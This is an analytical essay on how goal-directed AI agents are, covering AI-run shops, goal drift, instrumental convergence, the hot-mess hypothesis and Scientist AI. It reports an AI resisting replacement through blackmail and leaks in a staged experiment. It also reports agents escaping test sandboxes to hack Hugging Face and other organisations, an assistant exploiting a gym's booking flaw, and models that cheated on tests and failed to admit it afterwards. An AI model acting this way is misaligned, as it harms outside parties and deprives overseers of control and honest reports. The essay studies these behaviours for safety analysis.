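A model that does badly on a task may be unable to do better, or it may not be using all of its ability. Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to distinguish these two cases in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They tested models on the separate skills a task needs and used the results to estimate how well each model could do on the whole task if it used those skills fully. They then compared this estimate with the model's actual performance.

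Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from a set of blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give a tower of 40 centimetres, and the skill tests suggest the model could reach 100. If it builds a 70-centimetre tower, it has achieved half the improvement over random choice that it was capable of.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required them to gather information, exert mental effort and carry out plans. Most models did not use their full ability to pursue the goal they were given, and prompts that urged them to try harder helped only moderately. How fully a model used its ability was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from how well it performed.

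The method is more useful than MEG for deciding whether a failure matters, because it accounts for the agent's abilities. Rajcic and Søgaard agree that it could handle some of their odd cases, such as a stone that "craves" cheese but cannot move. The method's weakness is that the skill tests must cover every ability the task requires. Otherwise, a model that is good at each step but bad at combining them would appear not to be trying. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not apply to current ones.

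### Keeping a goal over time

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, describe goal persistence as continuing to pursue a goal despite obstacles by changing strategy. They treat it as separate from how much an agent does without asking people. For example, an agent could run unattended for a month but lose track of its task on the second day.

The longer an agent works, the more text its context contains besides its original instructions. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then put them under pressure from competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent.

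Running a shop is a much longer test, and people can check the accounts to see whether the agent met its goal. In the first well-known example, Project Vend, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, the premise was to let an agent run a business with no human input.

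*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on the first month, describes a shop that lost money. Staff persuaded Claude to give them discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were entitled to the staff discount, Claude announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Claude could work out a policy that served the goal, but did not keep to it.

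Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about several of the company's agents, describing them as "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". They used tools well and handled small tasks, but struggled with long-term planning and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

One explanation is that training also gave the models the goal of helping whoever writes to them, which competed with the goal in the prompt. Customers can exploit this helpfulness. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal persuaded a later version of the vending machine to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

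### The shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop run by Luna, an agent that uses Claude. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The goal may have been looser than that, since the company wrote in its launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, that Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

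Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, citing Der Spiegel, reports that the shop had just under $62,000 of its original $100,000 left. SFGate, as quoted by Slashdot, gives the balance as $60,000. The shop's cash had therefore fallen by about $40,000. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article about AGI, reported in September that the shop had lost $62,000 in four months, probably mistaking the remaining balance for the loss. The true loss could be larger than the fall in cash if the shop had unpaid bills, and Huxiu also reports that it was behind on its rent.

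The shop had taken in about $25,000 from 800 products, but Luna's use of Claude alone had cost about $26,000, so the shop had lost money even before counting stock and wages.

A loss doesn't show that Luna had stopped pursuing a profit. Many of its decisions fit that goal, such as hiring staff, ordering stock and negotiating terms with local artists who wanted to sell their work in the shop. Other decisions look like poorly judged attempts at it. Luna priced a book at $48 although the label underneath showed $25. It also wanted to do without price tags, so that customers would have to phone it to ask for prices, but the staff put tags on anyway.

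Luna's handling of a late employee is better evidence about persistence. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Luna had to be reminded of the policy. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out.

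Luna also had still not obtained a permit for the shop's awning and sign after about four months. Felix Carson, who works there, told Der Spiegel that a human manager would have done it long ago.

It is also hard to know how much of the shop's persistence comes from Luna. *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website written in Luna's voice, describes an agent that "own[s] the outcomes" and places orders without a human approving them in advance. But Carson told IEEE Spectrum, which Slashdot quotes, that he almost seemed to be running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions, for example when following them would leave the sales floor empty, though he also called Luna a "decent manager". His account is better evidence than Luna's, because a model's description of itself may just be what a shop manager would be expected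 to write.

Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm in a similar way, with an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. This solved the spoilage problem but lost track of the goal of making good sandwiches, since canned tomatoes make them worse.

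Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

These shops are weak evidence about models in general, because there are only a few of them and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Many new shops lose money in their first months. The forgotten policy and the returning discounts are more informative than the financial results, because they show the agent failing to carry through its own decisions. Both could also be partly failures of the harness, which has to store old decisions and show them to the model again when they are relevant.

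### Choosing a goal

In all these tests, people supplied the goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when they can choose their own goals. In each of 144 rounds of a potion-brewing game, the player picks one of six potions as a goal and then tries a sequence of two or four ingredients. The player learns only whether the sequence was right. Some recipes contain hints about others. Afterwards, the player takes a surprise test on all the potions.

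The researchers compared 175 people with five models, running each model 50 times. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. People explored widely and got 40% of their attempts right while learning. They got 64% right in the surprise test, although nobody had paid them to learn the recipes.

GPT-5 and Qwen succeeded more often than people during the free rounds but did worse in the test. They tended to find a recipe that worked and repeat it. Most models also chose the same potion twice in a row more often than people did, and most tended to prefer the first potion listed. Runs of the same model varied much less than people did. Asking models to reason step by step, or to act like human participants, made only a limited difference.

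Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. In the test, it scored almost perfectly on the potions it had been able to practise. It also cycled through the goals much as people did, so at least one language model can choose varied goals. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in the main experiment, and its performance dropped less between learning and testing when it reasoned first.

Molinaro and colleagues call the repetition a form of "reward hacking". That seems a little harsh, because the game's only feedback was success or failure, and a player who takes success as the aim should repeat a recipe that works. More interestingly, many people treated learning as worthwhile in itself, but most of the models did not behave that way. This matters for anyone who uses models to suggest research questions or to stand in for people in surveys.

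Andon Labs has since given newer models a more practical choice in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where they come up with their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. One, which sold same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503.

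GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales and lost an average of $89, but it came first because it spent so little. An agent that did nothing would have done better, so profit over three days is a poor measure of how hard an agent pursues profit. A longer run would be more informative. Andon Labs also set the final goal, so the models chose only how to pursue it.

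## Harmful actions by AI agents in tests and in use

The shop agents did badly mostly because they lost track of their goal. An agent can also do harm by pursuing its goal by means that nobody wanted. A staged experiment in 2025 made this danger widely known, and in the summer of 2026 agents broke into the systems of real organisations.

### The blackmail experiment

For Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies. Each model handled email for an invented firm and had a goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the firm's messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model could send email without approval. Nobody had told it to protect itself or to use what it knew about the affair.

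The researchers varied whether the firm's plans conflicted with the model's goal and whether the model faced replacement. When both were true, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. VentureBeat gives a range of 65% to 96% for leading models. When neither was true, the models did not blackmail the executive. The threat of replacement alone led some of them to do so. In a second scenario, a conflict over goals alone led models to leak confidential blueprints to a competitor.

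Wright told VentureBeat that in agentic misalignment, models "independently choose harmful actions to achieve their goals". The control runs support part of this description, because if the models had simply been malfunctioning, they should have sent threatening emails about equally often in every version. But the experiment can't show that any model cared about survival, because a model could produce the same emails by working out what a threatened agent would do.

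Instructions not to endanger people or spread personal information reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it. The researchers acknowledged that they had put the information about the affair and the shutdown side by side and left the model few other options. They also said they knew of no such case in real use.

### How later models behave

Blackmail in this test has since become rare, at least among Anthropic's models. The company reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in it. It is hard to know how far this improvement extends, because the test is famous. Descriptions of it are probably in the training data of every recent model, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real,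 but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

In other tests, 2026 models still break rules. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, counts a model as cheating if it takes a forbidden or out-of-scope action to achieve a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When the testers questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

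These rates can't be compared with the blackmail rates, because taking a shortcut in a hacking exercise is much less serious than threatening a person. But they show that a model can behave perfectly in one well-known scenario and still break explicit rules elsewhere.

### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July OpenAI said that an agent running on its models had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security test the week before (Reuters, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, triggering ‘unprecedented’ breach*, 2026). *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) gives the fullest general account. OpenAI had given the agents a problem to solve in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. The agents got online,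 concluded that Hugging Face would have the solution, and broke in to look for it.

About 700 agents were involved in the attack, according to METR and Redwood Research, which investigated it independently. They were among about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but began communicating with one another, sending 70,000 messages in a week and picking up tasks from each other. Hugging Face took days to detect the attack, and OpenAI took longer to realise that its own agents were responsible.

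Other disclosures followed within weeks. Anthropic said its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems on three occasions. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, reported on 6 August that Meta had also seen unexpected autonomous behaviour in cybersecurity testing.

*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures published by the AI Security Institute, which ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Working out how much more prone Mythos 5 is to such actions would also require the number of runs each model had.

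The incidents had different causes. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches* reports OpenAI's statement that, in both unapproved actions, its agent went online in ways the prompt had forbidden. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents could reach the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment. Anthropic had disclosed a similar misconfiguration the week before. Discussing the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that ignoring a prohibition and being improperly confined require different remedies. It adds that none of those events appears to have happened in ordinary commercial use.

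A smaller case occurred in August, when an Australian man asked his AI assistant to get him into a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a security flaw and used it to reserve places months further ahead than the gym allowed. Tuquero reports that when the man then asked for a better position on a waiting list, the assistant removed another customer from it. The harm was trivial, but nobody had switched off any safeguards for a hacking exercise, and millions of people might make the same request.

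### Did the agents have a will of their own?

Experts told Reuters that the incidents did not show machines developing their own will, according to a summary of the article by Kagi News (2026). The headline phrase "gone rogue" could mean that the agents had broken their limits or that they had turned against their makers, and the experts rejected the second reading. Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said the concern was that autonomous systems could exploit vulnerabilities to pursue their assigned goals in unexpected ways.

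The known facts fit this view well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to solve a test that OpenAI had given them. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Tuquero that developers train some agents to be highly persistent and sometimes give them impossible tasks, and that the agents sometimes respond by looking for ways to cheat. Reinforcement learning could easily produce this habit. If a program rewards every attempt that ends with the right answer without checking how the agent got it, training also reinforces successful cheating.

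Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to blaming the AI at all. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he says in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, and he argues that the agent followed its instructions. He is right about responsibility, since a company that removes safeguards and then fails to contain its agents can't blame the agents. His account of the agent's behaviour is less convincing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "just solve this task" had turned into something clearly unintended. He accepts the word "rogue" only in that sense, and doesn't mean that the model had malicious goals of its own. In the institute's tests, OpenAI's agent also did what its prompt prohibited, so it wasn't simply following instructions there.

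Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the attack to losing to a chess program, which is "just a program pursuing its objectives". The comparison is apt, but an AI agent, unlike a chess program, can act outside a game, so its lack of a will of its own is only partly reassuring.

### From any goal to a reason to resist

The best-known argument that AI could be catastrophic does not require a machine to be conscious, hate people or choose its own goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro began with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that, without special precautions, a sufficiently capable robot of this kind would resist being turned off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It would also acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because it could play better with more computing power. AlphaZero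 does none of this because its model of the world contains only the board and, unlike the robot's, does not include an off switch.

Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a very capable system would not necessarily have a good one. He also argued that a few intermediate aims, including staying in operation, keeping its goal unchanged and gaining resources, would help a system achieve most final goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

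A small calculation shows why the content of the goal hardly matters. Suppose an agent will complete its task with probability q if it keeps running, and people will switch it off first with probability p. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is

(1 − p) × q

Suppose that disabling the switch takes effort and lowers its chance of success by c, but guarantees that it keeps running. Its chance is then q − c, so disabling the switch is better for the task whenever

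p × q > c

With p at 0.2, q at 0.9 and c at 0.05, the agent succeeds 72% of the time if it leaves the switch alone and 85% of the time if it disables it. The same calculation applies to any task. But if p is only 0.01, because the task will be over in minutes, the agent succeeds 89% of the time if it leaves the switch alone and still 85% if it disables it. The agent therefore has much less reason to disable the switch during short tasks than during projects that last months.

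An agent may also give weight to doing as people ask. If d is that weight, in the same units, the agent disables the switch only when p × q is greater than c + d. Much of the work on AI safety is an attempt to make d large and keep it large in situations the developers did not foresee.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the argument by using decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that such an agent tends to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open later. He found no general tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe. But real AI systems don't have random desires. People build them to finish long projects in business and research, and money,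 computing power and access help with nearly all of those.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, points out in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that people don't fear many powerful AI systems, such as Tesla's self-driving software, going rogue. This is a good objection to the view that capability alone makes AI dangerous. But Omohundro's argument also requires a system that can reason about being switched off and act on that reasoning, which a program that only steers and brakes doesn't do.

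### Which steps the evidence supports

To get from a goal to a catastrophe, several things all have to be true:

- the system keeps pursuing a goal over a long period
- it can work out that access, resources or staying switched on would help
- its training has not given it a strong enough reason to hold back
- it can succeed even when people try to stop it

There is good evidence that models pursue goals through short tasks, but not that they do so over months. Luna, the agent that ran the San Francisco shop, forgot its own attendance policy. An agent that forgets its own policies, or forgets to apply for a permit, is unlikely to carry out a secret plan for a year, although better memory could change this quickly.

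The 2026 incidents support the idea that agents can work out what would help them. OpenAI's agents sought internet access and looked for the answer at another company because both were useful for the task, though nobody had told them to do either. This is a small case of what Omohundro predicted. However, Tuquero describes no agent that tried to avoid being switched off, so the evidence for that part of the prediction comes mainly from staged tests such as the blackmail experiment.

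The incidents also show that training does not reliably hold models back. In the institute's challenge, agents crossed the line in 8% of runs, so in the great majority they did not. A rate like that would be tolerable in a system that people use once. If every run carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one violation in 20 runs would be

1 − 0.918²⁰ ≈ 82%

The conditions were unusual, and failure rates in ordinary use are presumably far lower. But a company that runs an agent a million times a day would see a one-in-a-million failure about once a day.

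The evidence is weakest for the idea that current systems could win against determined people. The agents in the Hugging Face attack went unnoticed for days, which is worrying, but the company did detect them. Disrupting one company also falls far short of causing an irreversible catastrophe.

### Artificial scenarios and anecdotes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the AI Security Institute, criticised research of this kind and compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers who had grown fond of the animals reported striking exchanges, but often had only a handful of stories as evidence. When Herbert Terrace reviewed films of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that many of its signs copied what its teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in studies of "scheming"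 AI: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, no clear theory of what scheming is, and the use of words such as "wants" and "deceives" without first showing that they apply.

Some of these complaints apply to the blackmail experiment more than others. It had control conditions and many runs of each model, so it was not an anecdote. But it was highly artificial, and a model trained on fiction may have treated the affair as a cue for blackmail. Crash tests are also artificial, but they are useful because engineers know how the forces in them compare with those on a real road. Nobody knows how often a real agent will face anything like the blackmail scenario.

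A related objection is that the models were only playing a part, as chatbots do when they take on a character. If so, one might expect more blackmail when they regarded the situation as fictional, but Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it called the situation real. That is some evidence against simple play-acting, though what a model writes about its situation may not match whatever governs its behaviour. The objection matters less for the 2026 incidents, because Hugging Face had to deal with a real break-in whether or not the agents were playing a part.

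These incidents also weaken the complaint about staging, because nobody designed the tests to tempt agents into attacking outsiders. But the testers did ask the agents to hack something, and hacking the wrong target is less surprising than resorting to blackmail while handling office email. The gym booking is a better example of harm from an innocent request, although it is a single anecdote of the sort Summerfield and colleagues warn about.

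### Purposeful failures or a "hot mess"

Some researchers think that advanced AI will fail in a different way, by being erratic. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues split a model's errors into two parts. Bias is the error that remains when one averages over many runs, and variance is the scatter between runs. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from scatter:

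incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer to a question is 0. A model that answers 4 every time has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 4 half the time and −4 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16, so its incoherence is 1. Both models are off by 4 every time, but only the first errs in a consistent direction, as a system with the wrong goal would.

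Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no better or even worse. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This is a serious challenge to the classic argument, and the shops' mistakes fit it well. An agent that orders 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove is not pursuing a hidden goal. But incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while both kinds of error fall. If the squared bias drops from 16 to 1 and the variance from 16 to 4, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. The measure also concerns errors on a task, and an agent can vary its methods a great deal while aiming at the same result.

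The Hugging Face attack doesn't look like random failure, because 700 agents failing at random would not have ended up working on the same target. The agents were in contact with one another, so they are not 700 independent pieces of evidence, but their coordination was purposeful. In the institute's challenge, by contrast, most runs of the same task involved no violation. Current agents seem capable of both purposeful and random failure. Failures with no goal behind them can still kill people, as an industrial accident can, or an outdated record used in military targeting.

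### Building AI without agency

If the danger comes from capable systems pursuing goals, one remedy is to build capable systems that pursue no goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and colleagues propose such a design, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Boddy and Joseph summarise it as a system that would explain the world from observations but never act to please people or fulfil ideals.

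The design has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the data, and the other uses them to answer questions. The system does not bet on a single theory but weighs them all:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

The system adds up the theories' predictions, weighting each by the theory's probability. Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge will fail in a storm. One theory of the metal, with a probability of 0.7, gives a 10% chance of failure. Another, with a probability of 0.3, gives 60%. The system should answer 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 25%. It has no stake in whether the engineer strengthens the bridge or the bridge falls, so it has no reason to skew its answer to bring about either result.

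Ordinary text prediction has a similar property, which developers remove when they add reinforcement learning on long tasks. Bengio and colleagues hope to build a very capable system without that step. They think such a system could speed up scientific research and help guard against dangerous agents by estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm.

Whether the design can match agents in ability is unknown. Research involves choosing experiments as well as explaining results, and choosing well means acting with a purpose. A very good predictor could also easily become part of an agent. If someone repeatedly asks it which action would most likely make a company profitable, and a simple program carries out each answer, the combined system pursues profit even though the predictor does not. The proposal therefore depends on how people use the system as well as on how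 it works.

Others would restrict agents without giving them up. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues against systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", because the risks to people grow as people hand over more control. One example is hijacking, in which an outsider instructs an agent to leak confidential information. This can happen even when the agent has the right goal, since the attacker supplies a different one. Researchers at Hugging Face published the paper 17 months before the attack on their company.

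Boddy and Joseph suggest treating agency as an adjustable quantity. They would train probes to find directions in a model's activations that correspond to persistence, independence and rigid preferences, then add or subtract those directions while the model runs. A research assistant, for example, might have high independence but flexible preferences. Regulators could cap these settings for each use, and insurers could charge more for agents with high settings. They acknowledge that the approach still needs testing. The settings may not be separable from ability, because an agent that gives up easily also finishes less work.

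### Why companies build agents anyway

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen predicted in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only give advice would lose out to systems that act. A person has to read each piece of advice and carry it out, which is slow and expensive. An agent can also get better results from the same model, because it can choose what to look up, try something and learn from the outcome. This has happened in programming, where a coding agent can discover that its repair doesn't work instead of leaving the programmer to find out.

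A developer that sold only advice could lose customers to rivals whose agents do the work, and the world would be hardly any safer. This is an argument for rules that apply to every developer, though such rules would have to define which agents are too autonomous, and ordinary agents have clear benefits. For example, the Australian already knew that his fitness class was full, so a system without agency that told him this would not have helped.
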